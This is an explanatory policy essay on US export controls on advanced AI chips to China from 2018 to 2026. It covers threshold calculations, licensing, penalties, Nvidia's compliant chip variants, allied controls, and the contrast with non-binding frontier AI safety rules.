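# US chip export controls on China as binding AI rules, 2018 to 2026

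## How an export control works and what makes a rule binding

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted by law the sale to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. Anyone who wilfully breaks those restrictions can go to prison for up to 20 years. The companies that train the most capable AI models face nothing similar at the federal level. As of 4 December 2026, the national safety rules meant for them were either voluntary or still in bills that Congress had not passed. The contrast is puzzling because people cite rivalry with China as a reason both for the chip controls and against the safety rules.

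### Why chips, and who makes them

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training sets these weights by adjusting them a little at a time while running through huge quantities of data. Nearly all of the arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. An ordinary processor does relatively few of these steps at once, while an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 does many thousands. Developers link thousands of chips to train one model, and they need chips again to run the finished model for users. The industry calls this processing power compute.

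No single company produces compute from start to finish. Nvidia and AMD design chips, but a foundry manufactures them, most often TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry depends on machines from a few equipment makers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Applied Materials in the United States. Packaging firms join the chips to memory. Cloud companies buy the finished chips in bulk and rent them to customers, including AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A government can attach legal duties at any of these points. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), for instance, deals with foundries and packaging firms.

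Export controls suit chips better than software because chips are physical objects that come from few suppliers and that officials can count. Computing power is also concentrated, with about 90 per cent of the compute behind the most advanced systems in the United States and China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Remote access is the weak spot, because a developer in China can rent a chip in another country over a network without possessing it.

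### One chip sale, step by step

Suppose a distributor in California wants to sell 500 H100 chips to a cloud company in Shanghai. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods leaving the United States. If the distributor shipped from a warehouse in Taiwan instead, US law would still apply through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Almost all advanced chips are made with one or the other. A foreign-made chip covered by this rule stays under US law even after a foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026).

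The lawyers then look up the chip on the control list, where AI chips have the entry 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote that entry around a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 in the formula is there because the industry conventionally counts each step as two operations. Datasheets already count this way, so in practice one can multiply the advertised operations per second by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so including the length stops a seller from making a chip look weaker or stronger by choosing a convenient format. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

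Advertised speeds need some care. Chipmakers like to quote a rate for "sparse" calculations, in which the hardware skips numbers that are zero, but the rule counts only the dense rate. According to NVIDIA (2024), the dense rate is half the advertised one. For the faster version of the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, which leaves about 989 trillion without it. The cloud vendor page Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs* gives the 989 figure outright. So:

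989 × 16 = 15,824

The 8-bit figures give almost the same TPP, since the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Entry 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that.

A weaker chip can also qualify through its performance density, which is its TPP divided by its die area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with advanced, non-planar transistors counts towards that area. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 qualifies if its density is at least 5.92. At a TPP of exactly 1,600, the die must be about 270 square millimetres or smaller to qualify.

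Whether an export needs a licence also depends on its destination. The 2023 rule required licences for exports to three groups of countries, including those under a US arms embargo, such as China, but left out some close partners. A November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers whose parent company is American.

An export licence is government permission that the seller must hold before the goods move. A sale can require one because of who the buyer is, even if the product alone would not. BIS keeps an Entity List of named organisations to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence. The U.S. Code provides for such a list of persons alongside the list of goods. Under the chip rules, a subsidiary in Europe with a parent company in China does not count as a European buyer.

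The seller also needs a licence if the product will be used for work on supercomputers or to manufacture advanced chips. Since November 2026, the same has applied to products for a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million TPP, roughly the output of 760 H100s. That duty depends on what the seller knows, and National Law Review describes a customer's refusal to answer questions as a red flag that the seller must resolve before going ahead.

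BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a rule, by sending it a private "is informed" letter. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also legally counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Regulators have applied this idea to AI models as well as hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

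The California distributor needs a licence, so it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau requires a purchase order with the application and generally limits the licence to the quantity on that order. It also asks for the total TPP of each export item, which here is about 7.9 million.

Officials judge the application under a review policy, which sets their starting point. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can show some unusual reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. The H100 falls under both limits. The applicant must certify, among other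 things, that the sale will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before export. The easier policy covers only shipments from the United States, so the presumption of denial would still apply if the distributor had used its Taiwanese warehouse.

If the distributor ships without a licence, it can face criminal and civil penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, a wilful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A civil penalty requires no proof of wilfulness. The statute set its maximum at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum to $374,474 by January 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page. The sum has not changed since, because the White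 House budget office cancelled the next adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). If the 500 chips sold for $15 million, the civil maximum would be $30 million.

Losing the right to export may hurt a company that depends on exports more than a fine would. BIS can revoke the company's licences and bar it from export transactions, and other businesses are forbidden to take part in an export with a barred company. BIS can also impose a temporary ban of up to 180 days without first hearing from the company. People other than the seller also commit a violation if they knowingly finance, store or forward goods in connection with one. The U.S. Code allows subpoenas, seizures, undercover operations and arrests to find violators.

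### The 2018 Act and its exemptions

The legal authority for the chip controls comes from the Export Control Reform Act, which became law on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act gives the executive branch standing power to list goods, require licences and punish violations, so the executive can issue new chip rules without another vote in Congress.

It also frees BIS from much of the procedure that slows other agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before finalizing it, and a company harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section exempts export controls from both the comment process and this kind of court challenge. It keeps the right to a formal hearing before a civil penalty, and it requires the President to tell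 two congressional committees in advance about changes to the regulations and the reasons for them, though the committees cannot veto the changes. A company can still argue in court that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers under the statute, but those claims are much harder to win.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defends the exemption by arguing that it must act quickly. When some companies complained that the October 2022 rule had come without enough consultation or time to prepare, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. It took comments after the rule was in force, received 43 relevant ones, and changed parts of the rule in response. The argument for speed is fair where buyers can stockpile, but weaker for the many technical changes that nobody could exploit by buying early.

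Congress included the exemption in the 2018 Act despite long-standing criticism. The export law of 1979 contained an earlier version, and the National Academies described that law as the only major export control statute to shield the Commerce Department from ordinary court review in this way. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, called the exemption unnecessary and recommended repeal.

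BIS can loosen controls as quickly as it tightens them. The January 2026 rule that eased chip sales to China relied on the same exemption and took effect on the day of publication.

### Four tests of a binding rule

"Binding" can mean several things, and chip controls are more binding in some senses than in others. Four tests help to keep them apart:

1. The rule imposes a legal duty, so a company cannot simply opt out.
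2. A breach carries a sanction.
3. The government actually enforces the rule.
4. The official in charge cannot easily waive it.

A voluntary safety commitment fails the first test, even if the company making it is sincere, and so does a bill that never passes. Chip controls clearly impose a duty and carry a penalty for violating it.

Export controls can be enforced more or less strictly. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a Californian company that sold about $400,000 worth of polyvinyl alcohol brushes to two Chinese firms on the Entity List, committing 18 violations over three years. BIS pursued the case even though the product was ordinary, which suggests that companies must comply even when they sell minor goods. But the penalty was $1.7 million out of a possible $6.7 million or so at the current rate, and BIS suspended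 it. A single settlement also doesn't show how many violations go undetected.

Chip controls are weakest on waiver, because the agency that issues them can also suspend them or choose not to enforce them. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year its own rule extending controls to affiliates of listed companies. In May 2025 BIS had announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide chip licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. That rule stayed on the books until November 2026. The 2018 Act requires sellers to obey the regulations but leaves BIS very free to decide what those regulations require.

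The waiver test concerns the power to drop a requirement for a whole class of goods or buyers overnight, with little chance of a successful court challenge. Under such a power, a seller may be fully bound by a rule that is gone the next day. The power to grant individual licences does not raise the same worry. Every licensing system lets officials approve individual applications, and nobody concludes from this that drug approval is voluntary.

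### Frontier safety rules and the China race argument

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. A frontier safety rule requires such companies to test, report on, secure or hold back their models because of severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Chip export controls are not frontier safety rules, because they limit who may buy the hardware and leave an American developer free to train any model it likes at home.

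American reluctance to regulate AI is older than the current rivalry with China. The Regulatory Review's *The United States Regulates Artificial Intelligence with Export Controls* (2025) attributes it to a fear, which the industry shares, that heavy regulation would kill AI just as it was taking off. The China race argument adds that the United States must not restrain its own AI companies, or China would overtake it.

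The argument holds only if safety rules would slow American developers enough to matter given the size of their lead, Chinese developers would continue at full speed, and losing the lead would be worse than the dangers the rules were meant to reduce. None of these conditions is absurd or obviously true, and how much they matter depends on the rule. The argument applies fully to a requirement to delay a dangerous model, but it hardly applies to a requirement to guard model weights against theft, since a stolen model would help China catch up.

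The same rivalry justifies chip controls much more easily, because they are meant to slow China down. The controls still cost American chip companies sales.

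## From new powers in 2018 to the chip rule of October 2022

President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 as part of a much larger law, the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act. The export regulations needed a new legal basis because the export law of 1979 had lapsed. For most of the two decades before 2018, presidents had kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it each year.

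The same defence bill tightened the screening of foreign investment, largely because of Chinese purchases of American technology companies. Two parts of the export act later mattered for chips. One required the executive to identify and control "emerging and foundational" technologies, but only after a public comment period. The other let BIS control work Americans do abroad that helps foreign weapons programmes, even when the goods involved are not American. In 2022 BIS avoided the comment period and relied heavily on its power over Americans.

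### Huawei as the test case

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, on the Entity List along with dozens of its affiliates. But a listing covers only goods that fall under US law, and Huawei's best chips mostly did not. Huawei designed them and TSMC made them in Taiwan, partly on American machines, but the foreign direct product rule was then too narrow to cover chips made that way.

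In May 2020 BIS widened the rule for Huawei to cover chips that Huawei had designed and a foreign foundry made with listed American software or equipment. Huawei could still buy finished chips designed by other companies, so BIS extended the rule to those in August 2020. From then on, a foreign-made item needed a licence if it met two conditions. It had to come from listed American technology or software, or from a factory whose major equipment came from such technology or software. The seller also had to know that Huawei or a listed affiliate was a party to the deal, or that the item would go into something Huawei made, bought or ordered.

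TSMC, a Taiwanese company, stopped shipping to Huawei that September. It gave up one of its largest customers because of an American regulation, since it could not run its factories without American machines. BIS still considered individual applications for chips meant for 4G and older networks. One reason the restrictions were easy to apply to Huawei was that any seller could check the name on the order, but nobody had yet tried the same method on a whole country.

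### The letters to Nvidia and AMD

On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. The order came in an "is informed" letter. The public learned of it five days later only because Nvidia disclosed it to the Securities and Exchange Commission and warned that it might lose up to $400 million in sales (Fortune, 2022).

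According to Nvidia's filing, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*, future Nvidia chips would also need a licence if they roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. So would any system containing such a chip. AMD received similar instructions. According to Reuters' *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022), AMD had to stop sending its MI250 to China but believed it could keep selling the MI100.

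BIS based the letters on a provision about military use. Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022) says that BIS may require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will reach a military user in one of six countries, including China and Russia, and that it rarely sends such letters. The government softened the order almost immediately. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reports that Nvidia said on 1 September it had permission to continue the exports it needed to develop the H100. It could support American customers of the A100 until March 2023 and fill orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023.

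### Sullivan's change of doctrine

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the wider reasoning in a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the chip rule. He said the United States had followed a "sliding scale" in certain key technologies, staying only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

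The two aims affect where officials set the limit. To stay two generations ahead, they can raise it whenever American companies release better chips, which frees older chips for export. Under the new aim of the largest possible lead, they have no reason to raise it, and a fixed limit cuts China off from a growing share of the market as chips improve. The new aim also has no obvious stopping point, and Sullivan did not say how much American industry should give up for a slightly larger lead.

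He cited Russia as proof that export controls could do more than prevent dangerous sales. After the invasion of Ukraine, he said, allied restrictions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that controls could be a "new strategic asset" to penalize adversaries and weaken their forces over time. He listed AI among the computing technologies that drive scientific discovery, economic growth and military modernization. He did not mention the dangers that an advanced AI model might itself pose.

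Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) treats the October rule as the result of the approach Sullivan had previewed. The rule's timing and content fit that account, though the August letters show that officials had chosen which chips to restrict before he spoke.

### The chip threshold of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule on 7 October 2022. The limits on chipmaking equipment took effect that day, the restrictions on US persons on 12 October, and the controls on chips and supercomputers on 21 October.

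The rule created the control list entry 3A090, which in this first version covered a chip only if it met both of these conditions:

- operations per second (in trillions) × bit length ≥ 4,800
- data transfer to and from other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

The first condition is an early form of the TPP measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two examples of a chip exactly at the limit, one performing 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the other 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The transfer rate is the total in both directions over all of the chip's connections except those to its working memory. The figure the maker claimed in a manual or brochure counted as the true one, so a company could not advertise one speed to customers and report a lower one to the government.

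The entry covered any processor that met the two conditions, including graphics chips and chips built for a single task. A companion entry, 4A090, covered computers and circuit boards that contained these chips. A sale to China needed a licence, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS expected the whole rule to add 1,700 licence applications a year, about 1,600 of them from the chip and computer controls.

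### The A100 and the A800

Nvidia advertises the A100 at 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by 16 gives 4,992, just over the performance limit. The chip's transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second was exactly at the transfer limit. BIS had evidently based its limits on this chip, as the August letter had already done in words rather than numbers.

By early November Chinese server makers were offering a replacement, the A800. Euronews (2022) carried a Reuters report that a Chinese distributor listed the A800's transfer rate as 400 gigabytes per second. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that, by various accounts, the chip's other main specifications were the same as the A100's or close to them.

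| | Limit | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations × bit length | 4,800 | 4,992 | about 4,992 |
| Transfer rate (GB per second) | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Needs a licence for China under 3A090 | both limits reached | yes | no |

The A800 was as powerful as the A100 but stayed outside the entry because it met only one of its two conditions. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second claim mattered because the entry also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia also said that production had begun in the third quarter. This was before the rule came out if Nvidia meant the calendar quarter, or at most about three weeks after if it meant its own fiscal quarter. The company had known both conditions, at least roughly, since August.

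BIS had a sensible reason to look at the transfer rate, because chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging results. Fortune (2023) explains that chips with fast connections are uniquely suited to being networked in this way. A powerful chip with slow connections may be excellent in a single desktop computer but much less useful in a data centre.

Cutting the transfer rate from the A100's 600 gigabytes per second to 400 in the A800 slowed work only to a limited extent. Suppose a group of A100s spends 20 seconds out of every 100 exchanging data and the rest calculating. With A800s, the exchange takes 30 seconds, so the same work takes 110 seconds. Engineers can reduce the loss by letting the chips calculate while they send data, and a customer can recover much of the rest by buying more chips. Nvidia also cut the transfer rate for the H800, its version of the H100 for China.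 BIS removed the transfer-rate condition in 2023.

### Supercomputers

The rule also required a licence for many ordinary chips and computers if the seller knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 petaflops of 64-bit calculation or 200 petaflops of 32-bit calculation within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. Because of the space limit, which corresponds to about 6,400 square feet of floor, machines in different cities do not count together as one supercomputer.

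This control could also restrict sales of the A800. Nvidia's specifications list the A100 at up to 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 5,100 of them reach 100 petaflops. If the A800 kept that speed, a seller who knew that a Chinese customer was putting that many in one hall would have needed a licence, even though each chip alone could be exported without one. But the requirement depended on the seller's knowledge, and a customer could try to avoid it by buying in smaller lots or spreading the chips over several sites.

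### Chip factories and the machines inside them

BIS also tried to stop China from making such chips itself. It added entry 3B090, a list of eleven kinds of deposition machines, which lay down the extremely thin layers of metal that connect the transistors on a chip. The descriptions are detailed enough to specify the temperature of the silicon wafer and the size of the gaps in the metal. In a public briefing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said that these tools were essential for high-end chips and that only the United States produced them. China could not order them from a Dutch or Japanese supplier instead, so BIS did not have to wait for allies to agree.

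A much broader control depended on what a factory made. It applied to any item under US law, however ordinary, if the seller knew that it would help develop or produce chips at a factory in China that made one of these types:

| Type of chip | What it does | Factories covered |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | calculates | non-planar transistors, or a process of 16/14 nanometres or less |
| NAND memory | stores data with the power off | 128 layers or more |
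| DRAM memory | holds data that the processor is using | 18 nanometres half-pitch or less |

For transistors and DRAM, a smaller number means a more advanced process, while makers of NAND memory fit in more data by stacking more layers. The control therefore covered factories for phone chips and storage drives as well as those for AI chips. A supplier who did not know what a Chinese chip factory made still needed a licence to sell it chipmaking equipment, materials or software, because otherwise ignorance would have been an easy defence. The same requirement applied to components that a Chinese company could use to build its own chipmaking machines.

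BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, but judged them case by case if the factory belonged to a company headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. Foreign memory makers with plants in China therefore had a better chance of approval than their Chinese competitors.

### US persons

Some machines in Chinese factories contain little or nothing that US law covers, so BIS also restricted "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States. From 12 October they needed a licence to ship, help ship or service even wholly foreign items for the kinds of Chinese factory in the table. For example, an American engineer working for a Japanese toolmaker could no longer repair its machines at an advanced Chinese plant without a licence.

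The 2018 Act allows BIS to control Americans' support for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, but does not mention chip factories. BIS reasoned that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons. Ordinarily the control applies only to people who know that their work is helping a weapons programme, but BIS argued that China's policy of combining civilian and military industry made this too hard to tell. BIS has the power to "inform" people that they need a licence, so it published a rule informing everyone at once. The argument stretches the statute somewhat, since the rule covers even an engineer at a factory making storage chips for laptops. Because the 2018 Act limits court challenges, a challenge was unlikely to succeed.

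### The Huawei method for a whole country

BIS wrote two new foreign direct product rules and widened an older one. The advanced computing rule covered a foreign-made chip that met the 3A090 limits if it was made using listed American technology or in a plant built on that technology, and if the seller knew it was going to China. This rule applied the Huawei test to a country instead of a company. Another rule covered foreign-made parts for Chinese supercomputers.

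The advanced computing rule also covered chips that Chinese companies design themselves. Designing a chip usually involves American software, and the Chinese designer sends the finished plans to a foundry abroad. Under the rule, the designer needed a US licence to send those plans out of China, for example from Shanghai to Taiwan, if the chip would exceed the limits. BIS advised foundries to check for that licence, since going ahead without one was a violation.

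The third change applied to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. They included universities, chip designers, seven national supercomputing centres, and companies known for facial recognition, such as SenseTime and Megvii. A much wider range of foreign-made goods now needed a licence if one of the 28 was involved. BIS explained that many supercomputer parts made with American technology come from outside the United States, so ordinary controls would not cover them.

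BIS made some exceptions for existing business. Foreign and American companies could continue assembling and testing restricted chips in China for customers elsewhere until 7 April 2023. Goods already in transit on 7 October had a month to arrive. The new China licence requirement for chips and equipment did not apply to deemed exports, so a Chinese engineer in California could keep working with the technology without a new licence.

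### The reasons BIS gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave military use and surveillance as its reasons. It said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and to improve autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, and was using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The clearest example was the National University of Defense Technology, which had built two supercomputers with American processors. Officials believed China used these supercomputers for work on nuclear explosives. BIS added that China was using AI surveillance tools to monitor its citizens without regard for basic human rights.

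BIS did not include AI safety among its reasons. It mentioned AI often, including China's ambition to lead the world in it by 2030, but always as something the Chinese state would use. It did not discuss whether a developer might lose control of a model or whether a model might help a terrorist make a weapon. Nuclear weapons are a safety matter in the everyday sense, but BIS was concerned about China owning the computers. American companies were still free to build larger ones.

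The controls were broader than the reasons given for them. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes the announcement as referring to "high-end chips used in military applications", yet an online shop in Shanghai faced the same presumption of denial as a weapons laboratory. BIS argued that civilian and military users in China are too closely connected to separate. This is plausible for chips in a data centre, whose owner can let anyone use them. Still, a ban on nearly all Chinese buyers fits Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead at least as well as it fits a concern about military use.

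BIS also cited the urgency of the military threat as its reason for skipping the comment period that the 2018 Act requires for emerging and foundational technologies.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

On 4 October 2022, three days before the chip rule, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The *Blueprint* was meant to protect Americans from harm by automated systems, for example in hiring, lending and health care. It contained five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Under the first, developers should test a system before release, look for risks, monitor it in use and let independent evaluators examine it.

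Those steps resemble what a frontier safety rule would require, but the Blueprint imposed none of them. It stated that it was non-binding and did not constitute government policy. Unlike the chip rule published that Friday, it failed the first test of a binding rule, because a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

Much of the difference came from the two offices' powers. BIS had standing authority over exports, but neither the Office of Science and Technology Policy nor any other federal body had comparable authority over AI developers, although existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection still applied to some uses of AI. ChatGPT did not come out until 30 November, and hardly anyone in Washington was yet asking for frontier safety rules, so the week's events do not show that such rules were rejected because of the argument about a race with China.

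## The expansions of 2023 and 2024

Within weeks of the 2022 chip rule, Nvidia had found a way to stay outside it with the A800, which kept the computing power but had slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took about a year to close that gap. It made one quick change in January 2023, extending the controls to Macau because goods sold there could easily end up in mainland China.

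According to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), BIS announced two larger rules on 17 October 2023, one on chips and the other on the machines that make them. The chip rule took effect on 17 November.

### From connection speed to performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security said that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It did not explicitly say why it dropped the transfer-rate condition, but the A800 is probably the reason. In reply to one comment, it wrote that it was keeping the condition, but the entry it adopted contains no transfer rate. Under the new entry, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, whatever its transfer rate.

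A limit on TPP alone would have left another way out, because a company could sell several small chips in place of one large one. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824 on a die of about 814 square millimetres. If Nvidia cut that design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,956, safely under 4,800, and the customer would simply buy four times as many. BIS added performance density to prevent this:

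- whole H100: 15,824 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4
- one quarter: 3,956 ÷ 203.5 ≈ 19.4

Splitting a chip into smaller ones doesn't change its density, and both figures are far above the limit of 5.92. A designer can lower the density only by making the chip slow for its size, which wastes expensive silicon. Adding cheap, older silicon doesn't lower it, because that silicon doesn't count towards the area. BIS seems to have based the limit on the A100 again, since that chip's TPP of 4,992 and area of 826 square millimetres give a density of about 6.0.

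The density test doesn't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. A chip equal to a tenth of an H100 would have a TPP of about 1,582 and escape the controls altogether. But the buyer would have to link ten times as many chips to get the same total performance, and links between chips are much slower than the wiring inside one.

### The bands and the notification route

The new entry has two parts. 3A090.a covers the strongest chips and 3A090.b covers a weaker group that a rich buyer could still use to train large models. For chips meant for data centres, the bands work like this:

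| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to under 3.2 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,600 | outside | outside | outside | outside |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | outside | outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

A data-centre chip in 3A090.a needed a licence for China, and BIS would presume denial. For chips in 3A090.b, BIS created a lighter procedure called License Exception Notified Advanced Computing. The seller needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment on it. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the sale. If they raise no objection, the seller gets a confirmation number and can ship; otherwise, it cannot use the exception. The exception is never available for military buyers or uses.

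The rules are looser for desktop and gaming chips. The entry does not cover them below a TPP of 4,800, and above that the seller can use the notification route. BIS wanted to avoid restricting more and more consumer chips as they improve. The distinction depends on whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres, and BIS asked for comments on how to draw it more precisely.

BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year but only 200 additional licence applications. It also disclosed that the 2022 rule had produced fewer applications than the 1,700 BIS had predicted. Many sellers may have decided that applying was pointless because applications faced a presumption of denial.

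### The H800 and the H20

Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule. According to the trade press, it kept the H100's arithmetic speed for AI work but cut the transfer rate from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Under the October 2023 rule, the lower transfer rate no longer exempted the H800, because its total processing performance (TPP) was still more than three times the limit.

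Nvidia then designed the H20 for the new bands. Its reported speed is 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, on a die the size of the H100's:

- TPP: 148 × 16 = 2,368
- performance density: 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The chip would have fallen under 3A090.b at a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia kept it little more than 1 per cent below that. Its performance density also had to stay below 3.2, which at the chip's actual TPP required a die larger than 740 square millimetres. A smaller, cheaper die with the same speed would have been controlled.

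| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | about 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | about 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Transfer rate to other chips (GB per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Position under the October 2023 rule | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | outside |

The H20 has only about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, a far deeper cut than Nvidia had made for the A800. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and it has the H100's full transfer rate, which Nvidia could restore because BIS no longer limited it. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025.

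### Why memory bandwidth matters

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between a chip and its working memory. It matters most when a finished model is answering users, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token.

To generate one token, a chip running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights must read 70 gigabytes from memory and perform about 140 billion operations. An H20 takes about 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and half a millisecond to do the arithmetic at its 8-bit speed, so more arithmetic power would hardly help. An H100 has more arithmetic power but needs about 21 milliseconds to read the same weights, which makes the H20 slightly faster for a single user.

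The H100 regains its advantage when many people use the model at once. A chip can read the weights once and apply them to everyone's next token, so more users means more arithmetic but no more reading of weights. Ignoring the memory each conversation takes up, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at roughly 37 simultaneous users on an H20 and roughly 300 on an H100. Training also processes a lot of text at once, so it depends much more on arithmetic, and a buyer would need six or seven H20s to match one H100 for that work.

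*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit computing speed on Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. BIS had therefore limited computing speed, which was growing quickly, and left memory unrestricted even though it was scarcer.

### More countries, and the buyer's parent company

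BIS also responded to reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to other countries it had already listed for national security concerns, missile technology or an arms embargo, except for close partners. The additions included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

BIS would presume approval for countries on the wider list that were not under an arms embargo, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country such as China. A Saudi university could expect to get its chips, but a Chinese cloud company's Saudi subsidiary would probably be refused.

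The same parent-company test applied in the rest of the world. It covered the purchaser, the final user and any middleman who received the goods. But BIS had not settled exactly what "headquartered" meant, and it asked companies whether they could find out enough about a foreign buyer to apply the test.

A Chinese developer could still rent chips from a cloud company with no Chinese parent. BIS asked cloud providers whether they could recognize customers who were training large models, but did not yet require them to do so.

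A foundry may not know the TPP of a chip it makes to someone else's design, but it can estimate the number of transistors. BIS told foundries to treat an order from a Chinese-owned company as a warning sign if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. The foundry should then investigate before shipping.

### Japan and the Netherlands

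Restricting exports of American chipmaking machines achieves little if China can buy equally good ones elsewhere. ASML in the Netherlands dominates lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, and Japanese companies are strong in several other steps of chipmaking. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to submit its new controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agrees on common control lists. The group decides by consensus and Russia is a member that could block the controls, so separate agreements with allies were more promising.

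Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export control list in July 2023. In September, the Dutch government began requiring a licence to export ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which shine light through water to print finer detail. Neither rule named China, although China was the obvious concern.

The Dutch limit covered machines that can align one layer of a chip with the next to within 1.5 nanometres. It did not cover slightly older ASML models with an alignment error of up to 2.4 nanometres, even though a skilled factory could use them to make advanced chips.

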